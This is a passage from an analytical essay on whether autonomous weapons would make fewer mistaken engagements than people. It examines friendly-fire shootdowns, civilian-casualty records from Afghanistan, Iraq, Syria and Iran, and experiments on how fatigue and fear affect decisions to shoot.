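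The F-15s' equipment did not reliably identify the helicopters as friendly. The helicopters were sending the wrong code for one type of IFF, because nobody had told their crews that a different code applied inside the zone. A second, encrypted type should have worked, but the lead pilot got at most a brief friendly reply, and investigators never established why. The pilots then flew past the helicopters to identify them by sight. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks on stubby wings, which made them look more like Hinds. The lead pilot called them Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered that he could see two helicopters, and the leader took this as confirmation.

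The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft meant to control the airspace, had been in contact with the helicopters that morning. When the lead pilot reported his radar contact, the controllers didn't warn him that friendly helicopters were in the area.

Image-recognition software might have told a Black Hawk from a Hind better than a pilot glancing sideways from a fast jet, which is an argument for machines. But the fuel tanks could have misled the software too if its developers had trained it only on Black Hawks without them. A machine with only radar and IFF would have detected two aircraft that it could not confirm were friendly. Access to what the AWACS crew knew would probably have prevented the attack, whether a pilot or a machine was deciding.

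The decision to fire also fails the test that compares the harms. The helicopters weren't threatening anyone, so the harm of waiting, *L*, was small, while the harm of firing by mistake, *F*, was the death of everyone aboard both. The pilots should have had to be almost certain before firing. About eight minutes passed between the first radar contact and the shots, and they could have taken longer. A machine with its threshold set properly would have made another pass or asked again, and so would a pilot following stricter rules.

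### Ukraine International 752

Early on January 8, 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences went on high alert for retaliation. A few hours later, a Revolutionary Guards missile battery shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran's main airport, killing all 176 people aboard. A Guards general said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide whether to fire.

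According to Iran's accident investigators, the crew had moved the launcher without realigning it with north, so its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was flying away from the airport, but on the operator's screen it appeared to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator tried to report the target, couldn't get through to the command centre, and fired without the permission his orders required. He fired a second missile about half a minute later.

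A Canadian government team concluded that the shooting was not premeditated and criticised Iran for not explaining why its commanders had left the airspace open to airliners. The alert and the time pressure make it plausible that fear contributed, but the published evidence for the misaligned launcher is much stronger than the evidence for the operator's state of mind.

An automated battery with the same misaligned launcher would have computed the same false direction, with no sign that it was wrong. But the battery might still have detected a problem from the target's height, which the misalignment didn't affect. The aircraft was climbing through about 8,000 feet, and cruise missiles normally stay low. A feed from civil air traffic control would have shown either an automated system or a human operator that the aircraft was civilian.

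A simple software lock would have saved the airliner. If the launcher had been unable to fire without permission from the command centre, the engagement would have ended when the radio call failed. Such a system would have performed better than the operator because it would have had no weapons release authority.

### USS Gettysburg

The next shootdown took place in the Red Sea in the early hours of December 22, 2024, local time. The cruiser Gettysburg, which had a much later version of the Vincennes' combat system, was helping to defend the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman against the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Her crew mistook F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier for incoming cruise missiles. They fired at two of the fighters and hit one, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The carrier's group did face a real threat, having shot down two cruise missiles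 and two attack drones in the same attack, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

The Navy published its investigation a year later, with heavy redactions. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the sequence of events. Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had failed for about three hours that evening. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had also been faulty. After commanders reassigned strike aircraft to defend against drones, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on the Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. The ship's system labelled the two fighters "unknown" instead of "friendly". Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and the data link were working.

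The watch had recently changed, and the new operators didn't know about the IFF fault, The Washington Times (2025) reports, so they had no reason to distrust the label. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

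A little probability shows why not knowing about the fault mattered so much. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one unidentified contact in five is hostile, that a working IFF picks up a reply from 95 percent of friends, and that no enemy can reply. A contact that stays silent is then hostile with probability

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83.

If the IFF is broken and shows no replies at all, the lack of a reply is not evidence either way, and the probability stays at 0.2. A crew that weighs the two harms equally should fire if the IFF is working and hold fire if it is broken, even though the screen looks the same in both cases.

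A machine that can't detect that its IFF has failed will reach the same wrong answer, only sooner. To avoid this, it would have to monitor its sensors and discount them when they degrade. Software can do that, perhaps more reliably than sailors passing on a fault at the end of a shift. But in this case the software was partly at fault. Navy officials told TWZ that the IFF problem affected Aegis ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million on correcting the system's deficiencies. If software with a fault like that also had the authority to fire, every ship that ran it could make the same mistake.

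Fatigue appears in this case, but not as the central factor. Some sailors on watch had been on duty for more than nine hours, and WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025) lists fatigue among the factors. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the investigators' more cautious wording, that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the crew's understanding of events.

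Summaries of the same investigation differ in what they emphasise. The official one, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites a lack of joint training, group cohesion and "forceful backup" (subordinates speaking up firmly when they think a superior is wrong). It doesn't mention the faulty equipment. The Associated Press's *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* (2025) emphasises poor training and overreliance on technology. Someone who read only one summary could conclude that the crew had failed, or that the machines had, and the full sequence of events supports both conclusions. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, so the people who had to catch the machines' errors had little practice working together.

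Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that the investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and judged it wrong given all the information available to the crew. They did not accept his equipment as an excuse. They also found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shot.

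Whether a machine with the same data would also have fired depends on what "the same data" includes. A machine relying on the ship's track labels would probably have shot at the same jets. If it also had the flight schedule, the radio traffic and the record of equipment faults, and could weigh them against each other, it would have had a good chance of holding fire. The redactions make it impossible to say which piece of information should have been decisive.

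The mistake continued after the first missile. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the officer running the group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The second crew watched a missile pass one or two plane-lengths behind them. A machine could stop firing within a fraction of a second of an order, but someone would still have to give the order, or the machine would have to interpret a shout on the radio correctly.

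### Kuwait and Hormuz, 2026

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) reports that one of the pilots ejected, returned to flying and was hit again about a month later by a surface-to-air missile over Iran. The loss of three friendly aircraft suggests a mistake that applied to all of them, such as one wrong label for the whole formation or an IFF code that the defenders didn't have, but that is a guess. Until an investigation establishes what the shooters believed and what their instruments showed, nobody can say whether a machine would have avoided shooting down the jets.

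On December 4, 2026, an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Two days later US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said the preliminary cause was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*, reports that the pilot is in good condition and that it isn't clear whether anything hit the jet directly. Iranian forces had been launching drones and missiles at shipping and American forces in the area, so the shooter may have been under pressure, like the crew of the Gettysburg.

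"Incorrect targeting" describes the final error, which could have happened because a pilot panicked, a radar merged two tracks or a headquarters passed on the wrong position. Each cause would need a different remedy. Central Command says a full investigation is under way.

### The shots that crews held back

All six cases are failures by people, because these investigations begin only after someone has fired. This biases any comparison based on them in favour of machines. A machine that would have avoided most of the known shootdowns might still attack aircraft that people correctly left alone.

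Investigations of aircraft shot down by mistake don't show how often a machine would shoot at the friendly aircraft that crews spared. Suppose that crews meet 1,000 friendly aircraft that look suspicious on their screens and shoot at five. Investigators conclude that a machine would have spared four of the five. The machine would make fewer mistakes overall only if it shot at fewer than four of the 995 aircraft that the crews spared, an error rate below about 0.4 percent.

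A few of these decisions not to fire become public. The captain of the Sides did not fire on Iran Air 655. WHRO reports that the crew of the Gettysburg was about to fire at a third jet when someone shouted "abort". That person was as tired as the rest of the watch and had the same unreliable equipment.

The British researchers and their allied colleagues wanted armed forces to record such near misses, including cases where someone prepared to fire and realised at the last moment that the target was friendly. They expected few reports from real operations, since people are reluctant to admit how close they came to attacking their own side. Friendly fire can go unrecognised even when the shots hit. The Office of Technology Assessment recounts that after a night battle off Guadalcanal in 1942, the crew of the cruiser Atlanta found 19 hits from shells containing green dye, the colour that another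 American cruiser used to mark where its shots fell. For decades military writers assumed that friendly fire caused about 2 percent of casualties, but the Office found figures of 12 percent or more where good medical records existed.

Training exercises can supply part of the missing data. Instruments on both sides can log each shot and the true identity of each target, and observers can ask the crews afterwards what they believed. The researchers thought this data was useful but had reservations, because nobody in an exercise expects to die and soldiers sometimes use exercises to settle scores from the bar the night before.

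## Records of civilians killed in air strikes

Investigators can usually establish what aircraft was shot down, but people may disagree for years about whether those killed in a bombed house were fighters or civilians. Counts of civilian casualties are therefore weaker evidence about any one attack than shootdown investigations. But they cover far more attacks, and researchers have used them to estimate how much of the harm begins with misidentification.

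### Half, 17 percent or 4 percent

The highest estimate is from Larry Lewis's 2018 report for CNA. He attributes about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan to misidentification, in which troops aimed at civilians they mistook for military targets. The rest were mostly people whom nobody had noticed near a real target. His figure includes ground fire as well as air strikes, and he gives no date range or number of incidents for it. His three examples date from 2010 and 2011. In one, a sniper shot a farmer who had climbed out of a ditch holding something that looked like a weapon.

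The lower estimates come from the air war against the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria. Azmat Khan, a New York Times reporter, used information requests and a lawsuit to obtain 1,311 of the US military's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties, out of at least 2,866. They cover strikes between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had accepted 216 of the reports as "credible", meaning the strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) found that misidentification was involved in 4 percent of the accepted cases, or about nine.

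Reporters also visited the sites of 60 cases that the military had accepted and about three dozen that it had rejected or not yet assessed. In 35 of the accepted cases, they could find the exact point of impact and interview survivors and witnesses. Misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of the incidents at the sites they visited.

| Source of the count | Place and period | Misidentification | Failure to notice civilians |
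|---|---|---|---|
| CNA | Afghanistan, air and ground, no dates stated | About half of casualties | Not given separately |
| US military assessments, analysed by Khan | Iraq and Syria, air only, 2014–2018 | 4 percent of accepted cases | A fifth of accepted cases |
| Sites that reporters visited, from Khan | Iraq and Syria, air only | 17 percent of incidents, nearly a third of casualties | 37 percent of accepted cases, nearly three-quarters of casualties |

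The law review article *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) repeats the 4, 17 and 37 percent figures correctly. However, it attributes "nearly a third" of casualties to the cases that the military accepted, whereas the original report attributes them to the sites that reporters visited. The original reading makes more sense, because the figure appears in the same sentence as the 17 percent.

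Part of the disagreement comes from the use of different units. Lewis counted casualties, while the 4 and 17 percent are shares of incidents. Measured in casualties, the shares are about half in Afghanistan and nearly a third at the visited sites. The sample of visited sites is also small and was not random. If the 17 percent refers to the 35 cases that reporters could check fully, it represents six incidents. Even in a random sample, six out of 35 would be compatible with a true share from about 8 to 33 percent.

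Definitions could account for much of the remaining difference. In July 2016 US special operations forces bombed what they took to be three ISIS "staging areas" at Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, and reported killing 85 fighters. Khan's team found that the targets were houses where villagers had gathered for safety, and that more than 120 villagers had died. Khan discusses Tokhar as a failure to detect civilians, but it could equally be classed as a misidentification, since the attackers took civilian houses for a military position. Reclassifying this one strike could greatly change the share of casualties attributed to each type of error.

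### Deaths that the records miss

The military's own figure of 4 percent is almost certainly too low because of how it checked its strikes. Investigators visited the site in only one of the 1,311 assessments and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. They relied mainly on aerial video, often only seconds or minutes long.

Video is good at revealing when a civilian enters the target area after a missile has been launched, as when a man pushes a cart into the picture. Such cases make up more than half of those the military accepted, though only 10 percent of the casualties it acknowledged. Video is very bad at revealing misidentifications, because if a crew has wrongly labelled a man as a fighter, the recording appears to show a fighter being killed. To correct the record, someone who knew him has to come forward, and the military has to believe them. Lewis and a colleague made a similar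 point in a dissenting footnote to a 2018 Pentagon study, which said that with few troops on the ground, the military would systematically undercount misidentifications.

The Afghan cases show how troops on the ground changed this. In May 2011, US soldiers in Kunar fired on what they took to be four armed men. Within an hour, the district police told the soldiers that they had killed one girl and wounded four others. The girls had been cutting grass with sickles. In Mosul in January 2017, a strike on a supposed headquarters for foreign fighters killed 16 civilians in three homes. The military reviewed 82 seconds of video, saw no dead civilians and rejected the report. It acknowledged the deaths more than three years later, after Khan kept asking.

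Official totals have the same weakness. The military counted 1,417 civilian deaths from air strikes in the campaign against ISIS. Khan found a toll nearly twice the official one in cases that the military had accepted and that journalists or aid groups had not already investigated on the ground. Official totals can also include deaths the military did not cause. The Intercept (2021) and the monitoring group Airwars found that the Pentagon had accepted blame for 50 deaths in 11 strikes, but that other countries had carried out nine of those strikes.

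More recent counts may be even less reliable. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's figure for 2025 leaves out strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) quotes government officials who called the Pentagon's report a "joke". *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has also scrapped a database of records and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Showing that a machine makes fewer mistakes than people requires knowing how many mistakes people make, which the United States is now less able to measure.

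### Uruzgan, 2010

Before dawn on February 21, 2010, a US Special Forces team was waiting with Afghan troops in Uruzgan province when it received intelligence that the enemy was about to attack. The crew of a Predator drone saw two SUVs driving towards the team and assumed they carried enemy fighters. The crew followed the SUVs for about three and a half hours. A pickup truck joined them, they changed direction several times, and the passengers stopped to pray. By the end, the vehicles were about 12 kilometres from the troops.

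Image analysts at another site were watching the same video. They often described what they saw as less threatening than the drone crew did, and they reported seeing children. But the analysts had no direct contact with the team on the ground, which heard only the crew's version and never learned about the children. The team called in helicopters, which attacked with missiles and then rockets. CNA reports 23 civilian casualties.

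This counts as misidentification, but the people best trained to interpret the video had at least partly recognized the error. A machine aboard the helicopter would have had the same grounds to fire if it had received only the drone crew's description. Sending the analysts' messages straight to the ground commander, which ordinary chat software can do, might well have prevented the attack. Waiting might well have prevented it too, and would have done little harm because the vehicles were moving away.

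The helicopter pilots limited the harm by ceasing fire when they noticed people running from the vehicles in bright clothes of the kind Afghan women often wear. They reported that they might have hit civilians. A machine would have done the same only if its designers had programmed it to treat bright clothing as a reason to stop, or if it had learned this from examples.

### Kabul, 2021

On August 29, 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone crew followed a car that it believed was carrying explosives for an ISIS attack. The strike killed the driver, who worked for a US charity, and nine other civilians, including seven children in his family. According to Hathaway and Khan, the crew and its analysts had taken several of the driver's actions as signs of a plot, including loading a package "gingerly", stopping at a Taliban checkpoint, and opening and shutting a gate.

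Suppose intelligence gives a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a driver has a bomb, and analysts then see him do three ordinary things. If innocent drivers do each of them as often as bombers do, the actions are not evidence that he has a bomb, and the odds are still 1 to 9. But if the analysts reason as above and treat each one as doubling the odds, they wrongly arrive at 8 to 9, or 47 percent.

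Military records from Iraq and Syria contain many similar mistakes. In May 2017, according to Airwars, US-led forces attacked a vehicle because of its speed. In Mosul in September 2015, a strike hit two homes and killed four civilians after analysts saw up to seven men outside, some opening and closing a gate. Nobody had seen a weapon, but a later review explained that ISIS fighters often hid theirs. If analysts treat men as fighters whether or not they see a weapon, not seeing one cannot alert them to a mistake.

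Good software should do better at this than tired or excited analysts, because it can apply the same arithmetic each time. But it would need data on how often innocent people do each thing, which is hard to collect in a city at war. Training it on records of past strikes could also introduce errors, because every civilian whom the military wrongly recorded as a fighter would become an example of what a fighter looks like.

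Watching a target for longer doesn't always help people who have already decided what it is. Airwars reports that in December 2016, US-led forces watched a building in Raqqa for six hours, wrongly concluded that the people there had weapons and tactical vests, and killed at least seven civilians. Khan found that misidentification was just as common in strikes planned long in advance as in hurried ones.

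### Belgrade and Minab

In the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the error came even earlier, in wrong coordinates that several reviews failed to catch. Adding reviews helps only if the reviewers use different evidence. Suppose each of three reviewers catches a wrong target 80 percent of the time. If they work from separate sources, all three miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 of cases, or 0.8 percent. If they all rely on the same map and miss the same errors, the second and third reviewers add nothing, and a wrong target gets through 20 percent of the time. A machine that checks targets against that map would miss those errors too.

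Old information had also misled the planners of strikes on Tabqa, Syria, in March 2017. They identified one building as an ISIS headquarters from a single report that was almost six months old. The intelligence on a supposed weapons factory was 10 and 28 months old and indicated that the building had been a bakery. The military accepted that strikes on two headquarters had killed ten civilians but rejected claims of deaths at the factory.

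On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026) has identified by name at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children. Early reports gave higher totals, and an Iranian prosecutor later reduced the official toll from 168 to 156. According to a preliminary US military finding reported in March, officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The school building was once part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base, but satellite images show that a wall was built between them sometime between 2013 and 2016.

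The cause is fairly well established, though the US government has been slow to confirm it. An independent investigation went to Central Command in April. An official told KEYT that further study had delayed it because the failures went back years and involved several layers. In an October 8 letter, the Office of Rep. Crow (2026) complained that the Pentagon had not publicly accepted responsibility or released its findings. A week later, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections.

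AI's role is much less clear. The school was on a US target list, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people for the mistake. Semafor's reporter noted that public information showed a school there, but that a reviewer with only the old data would have had little reason for doubt. US forces used Maven, a planning system that combines data from many sensors, throughout the war. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* mentions critics who think overreliance on AI led to targeting errors. But it isn't publicly established that software proposed the school as a target, or that a slower process would have caught the mistake.

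Software might have caught the error. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school, in part because its databases weren't connected. Targeting experts suggested an automatic check against public services such as Google Maps, which could flag a conflict for a person to examine. Comparing old and new satellite images might also have revealed the wall and the separate entrance. A program can run either check days before an attack without any authority to fire, and giving a program that authority would not have prevented the strike if it relied on the old data.

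### Moving decisions earlier in Afghanistan

The strongest evidence that better preparation can save civilians comes from Afghanistan. In 2005 President Hamid Karzai asked foreign forces to reduce civilian casualties. They adopted new rules for approving operations that year, a directive in 2007 and a revised one in 2008, but the worst incidents continued. In May 2009 a US attack at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians, by American estimates. The new commander of the international force, General Stanley McChrystal, then made protecting Afghans a priority because civilian deaths were undermining the mission.

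His staff changed how units prepared. Planners considered the risk to civilians before an operation and looked for other ways to carry it out. For example, they could place snipers in advance so troops who came under fire would have less need for artillery or bombs. The military spent more time using drones and other sensors to record the "pattern of life", the normal routine of an area, so troops would be less likely to mistake farming or a family gathering for hostile activity. It also improved training and gave every soldier going to Afghanistan a handbook of lessons from actual incidents.

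Civilian casualties caused by the international force fell over time. CNA attributes much of the decline to troops having fewer decisions to make in the heat of the moment after the changes. Lewis found no apparent harm to the mission and no increase in friendly casualties, and in some settings the troops became more effective. People made all these decisions, and no machine had the authority to fire.

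This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the war may have contributed to the fall in casualties. Several reforms also took effect together, so it is unclear which of them worked. Many mistakes still happened after McChrystal took over, including the Uruzgan strike, the sniper's shooting of the farmer and the attack on the girls in Kunar.

The gains were also easy to lose. From 2005, US forces in Iraq had made progress in reducing shootings of civilians at checkpoints and during convoys, but commanders in Afghanistan didn't adopt those lessons. Lewis wrote in 2018 that the campaign against ISIS had applied the Afghan lessons from its first day. Yet Khan's records from that campaign include checks for civilians that lasted as little as 11 seconds, partly because there weren't enough drones. Lewis later told her that the military had developed precise weapons, but "we don't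 use them to buy down risk for civilians". It used them to attack places it would once have avoided, such as city streets. Better machine targeting could also lead militaries to attack places they now avoid.

The Pentagon set up a programme in 2022 to make planning to protect civilians permanent. It called for mapping where civilians were before and during operations. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Crow's letter cites reports that Central Command's civilian-protection staff had fallen from more than ten people to one.

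### What a better final decision could prevent

Some attacks do go wrong at the moment of firing. On January 13, 2017, an American drone hit a building in Mosul where three families were sheltering from the fighting. The weapon malfunctioned, so the building only partly collapsed. Qusay Saad pulled his baby daughter out of the rubble and handed her to his wife. A second strike then killed his wife and daughter. Military reviewers later saw on the video that eight unarmed people, some apparently children, had been moving about in the ruins between the strikes. The crew hadn't reported any civilians. The reviewers blamed the drone's angle for obscuring them, but software searching the same video for people might have found them in time.

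Khan's figures from the visited sites allow a rough estimate of how much harm is like this. Misidentification accounted for nearly a third of casualties and failure to notice civilians for nearly three-quarters, with some overlap. But many of the unnoticed civilians were under roofs, trees or awnings, where neither a pilot nor a program could have seen them from above. Many of the misidentifications came from beliefs that planners had formed long before. Suppose that an excellent final decision would have saved half of the people whom the military misidentified and a quarter of those whom it failed to notice. It would have prevented about

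1/3 × 1/2 + 3/4 × 1/4 ≈ 0.35

of the casualties, or somewhat less because of the overlap. If it could have saved half of the unnoticed people, the result would be about 0.54. Both fractions are guesses, but the final decision would have to be extremely good to prevent most of the harm.

Explosions set off by the attack itself are a particular obstacle, and they played a part in half of the casualties at the visited sites. In June 2015 US planners prepared a strike on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and predicted no civilian deaths. The explosion killed as many as 70 people, many of them from displaced families living nearby. A senior targeting officer told investigators that his staff had spent hours reworking the plan to get the estimate low enough for approval. Commanders who want a particular answer can rework the inputs to a machine in the same way.

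Software could help more with people who walk into danger after a launch. It could watch a wider area than a camera zoomed in on the target, and steer the weapon away if they approach. To do this, it would need the authority to call off an attack. A government could give a machine that authority while people keep the authority to start an attack. Better decisions can't prevent every technical failure. Crow's letter cites a report that a US weapon missed a communications site in Kuhestak, Iran, in September 2026. The strike killed five people at or near a wedding.

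Final decisions probably matter more in ground combat, where soldiers have to judge a stranger within seconds and can't postpone the shot to check a database. Lewis's estimate of one-half includes this kind of fighting. Heller and Ramos trust machines least in this setting.

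## Experiments on people: fatigue, fear and reliance on machine advice

Experimenters can put the same soldiers through the same task tired and rested and count the wrong shots, a comparison that is impossible with a real shootdown. These experiments are the most direct test of the argument's first premise, that people commit wrongful engagements partly because they are exhausted, frightened or angry. Other experiments bear on the second premise, which compares a machine with a person who has a machine's advice.

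### Tired soldiers aim as well but choose worse

Head, Tenan and colleagues (2017), in *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, tested 20 US infantrymen with live ammunition. Each man shot on two days. Before one session he spent 49 minutes on a monotonous, tiring computer task, pressing a button whenever a digit other than 3 appeared. Before the other he watched a documentary about trains. On the range, silhouettes popped up for 0.6 seconds at 25, 50 or 100 metres. White lines on each silhouette formed an upright T if the soldier should shoot and a crooked T if he shouldn't. Four out of five silhouettes were marked to be shot.

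Wrong shots rose from 32 percent after the film to 48 percent after the computer task. The men's aim didn't measurably change. They hit 78 percent of targets after the film and 76 percent after the task.

That is a large effect for less than an hour of dull work. In the break-even model, a machine that made this mistake 40 percent more often than fresh soldiers would still make it less often than tired ones. But the drill probably exaggerates the effect, because the computer task wore down the same ability the shooting test measured, which is holding back a habitual response. Head and colleagues also counted shots fired between targets as wrong. The men took 0.79 seconds on average to fire at silhouettes that stayed up for only 0.6 seconds, so some errors may have been late shots rather than bad choices.

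Experiments on sleep loss show a similar difference between its effects on aim and on judgement, though less consistently. *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers*, a review, includes a 2019 experiment on 15 soldiers who slept two hours a night. They made more friend-or-foe errors when they had a lot to keep in mind, but hit enemy targets as accurately as before. However, *Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning* cites tests in which sleep loss worsened the aim of ordinary troops, though not that of special forces. UT Austin's *Sleep deprivation negatively affects split second decision making study shows* (2009) describes a classification task that involved no shooting. The 28 rested West Point cadets improved from 74 to 78.3 percent correct from one day to the next, while the 21 who had stayed awake got 2.4 percent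 worse.

In *A virtual reality test to evaluate dismounted soldiers’ cognitive and psychomotor performance*, Koedijk, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 32 Dutch soldiers clear virtual rooms with a replica rifle before and after a night without sleep. The lost night made no significant difference to how often they shot unarmed people. The test could easily have missed an effect, because everyone did the sleepless round second, after practice, and a soldier could make at most four such errors in a round. Experience seemed to matter more than sleep, since special-forces operators averaged 0.27 errors and support soldiers 0.88. Selection may explain part of that gap, but the gap still suggests that armed forces can reduce these errors without taking people out of the decision.

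### Seeing a friend and firing anyway

Head and colleagues explain the extra wrong shots as a failure to stop. A soldier who has fired at one target after another gets into the habit of firing, and the movement is under way before he can cancel it, even though he may know that the silhouette isn't a target. As evidence, they report that after the computer task, men who fired faster tended to make more wrong shots (a correlation of −0.62 between response time and errors). After the film, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance. They also cite earlier simulator work that found more wrong shots when most of the figures were enemies. *Examining cognition in action* also reports that laboratory tests of attentional control predict how soldiers perform on combat-like tasks in augmented reality.

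Research on police officers puts more emphasis on what officers fail to see. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a 2026 review of 15 eye-tracking studies, finds that officers who correctly shoot or hold fire tend to be looking in the right place. In one study, elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect increased the share of their fixations on the object in his hand from 18 to 71 percent.

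Recognition software could help an officer who never looked at the hand, but it would not stop a soldier who saw the signal and fired anyway unless it could also lock the trigger. Habit is less likely to cause a missile launch, which takes several deliberate steps, than a burst of rifle fire.

### A lower threshold for shooting

Tired people may also see as well as ever but act on less evidence. In *Experimental sleep loss, racial bias, and the decision criterion to shoot*, Scullin, Hebl and colleagues (2020) assigned 40 young adults to normal or late bedtimes for four nights. The normal-bedtime group averaged 7.7 hours of sleep and the late-bedtime group 6.2. Participants then had to decide quickly whether to "shoot" men on a screen, some of whom held guns.

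The analysis used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. It starts from the hit rate, here the share of armed men that a participant shoots, and the false alarm rate, the share of unarmed men that the participant shoots. With *z* standing for the number of standard deviations on a normal curve that corresponds to a given proportion,

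sensitivity = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)].

Sensitivity didn't differ significantly between the groups. The criterion, which is negative when participants lean towards shooting, averaged −0.025 in the rested group and −0.155 in the group that slept less. If sensitivity is 2, a value chosen only for illustration, that shift raises the false alarm rate from 16.5 to 19.9 percent and lowers the share of armed men whom participants fail to shoot from 15.3 to 12.4 percent.

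So mild sleep loss acted like a change in the threshold *F* / (*F* + *L*), although nothing about the two harms had changed. Software has an advantage here, because its threshold stays where its designers put it. But the effect of sleep loss is small, and in the raw data wrong shots were rare and didn't differ significantly between the groups. The rested participants were more cautious than the others only about shooting white men, so rest didn't make people even-handed. Scullin and colleagues cite another study in which students who had stayed up all night did shoot more unarmed targets, and caffeine didn't help.

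### Tired planners

Fatigue also affects the decisions people make before a fight. Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik (2013), in *The impact of partial sleep deprivation on military naval officers’ ability*, tested Norwegian naval cadets in linked ship simulators, once rested and once after five days on about two and a half hours' sleep. Half the cadets did the rested test first. After a briefing and 20 minutes' planning, each cadet listed every tactical and moral problem that might come up. Moral problems included the risk to civilians from artillery and the lack of data for telling enemies from locals. Rested cadets listed an average of 4.7 tactical and 3.0 moral problems, and tired cadets listed 3.5 and 2.0.

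The problems that the tired cadets listed were not significantly less important on average, so they seem to have noticed fewer problems but could still tell which ones mattered. *Battlefield ethics training* cites similar findings. Sleep loss makes people worse at recognising a moral issue and slower to decide, but in at least one study their moral decisions were no worse.

Heller's defence of autonomous weapons relies on the people who set the rules before the battle being rested. Engineers at home may be, but a staff officer who chooses a machine's area and targets at three in the morning may be as tired as any gunner. Miller, Matsangas and Shattuck (2007) recount in *Fatigue and its Effect on Performance in Military Environments* that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one battalion drove off and left an artillery battery asleep by the road.

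*The impact of sleep deprivation on decision making*, a review, concludes that short-term sleep loss does not harm performance on complex rule-based tasks, apparently because people find them interesting and make an effort. It does harm decisions that involve surprises, distraction, changes of plan and communication. This complicates the argument that machines should take over from tired people, who can still do the rule-based work that software does most dependably. They need more help with surprises, which critics such as Ramos trust software least to handle.

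### Fear and anger

In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, 24 trainees with non-lethal ammunition each faced three role players. All 24 shot the armed attacker. Six shot an unarmed person who behaved aggressively, and two shot an unarmed person who was passive, although the unarmed role players had instructions to obey every command. One trainee shot both, so five shot only the aggressive person and one shot only the passive one. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The drill shows that people under pressure sometimes shoot compliant, unarmed people, but it had no calm version for comparison, so it can't show how much of this is due to fear. Other police experiments have found that stress affects both the choice of whom to shoot and the accuracy of the shot, and the experiments that Heller collects had similar results.

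Officers have a sound reason to shoot quickly. *Shoot or Don't Shoot* describes an experiment in which suspects holding a gun pointed at the ground needed 0.36 seconds on average to raise it and fire. Officers who were already aiming at them needed 0.38 seconds to fire back. An officer who waits to be sure may therefore die, which supports Arkin's point about self-preservation, at least for close combat.

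It is uncertain how far these experiments apply to war, because nobody in a simulator is in danger. *Heart rate of fire* describes the US Marine Corps' main shooting trainer, in which people stand 15 feet from a projected picture about six feet wide and fire an infrared laser at it. Real danger might lead people to fire many more wrong shots, but knowing that a real person will die might lead them to fire fewer. Results about fear for one's life hardly apply to drone crews, although these crews do watch targets for hours and can develop post-traumatic stress disorder. Most of the experiments also test people with guns, whereas people at consoles make the decisions in air defence.

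In the 2006 Army survey that Arkin cites, very angry troops reported mistreating people about twice as often as less angry troops. The survey was not an experiment, and heavy fighting could have caused both the anger and the mistreatment. Some troops who had mistreated people presumably didn't admit it.

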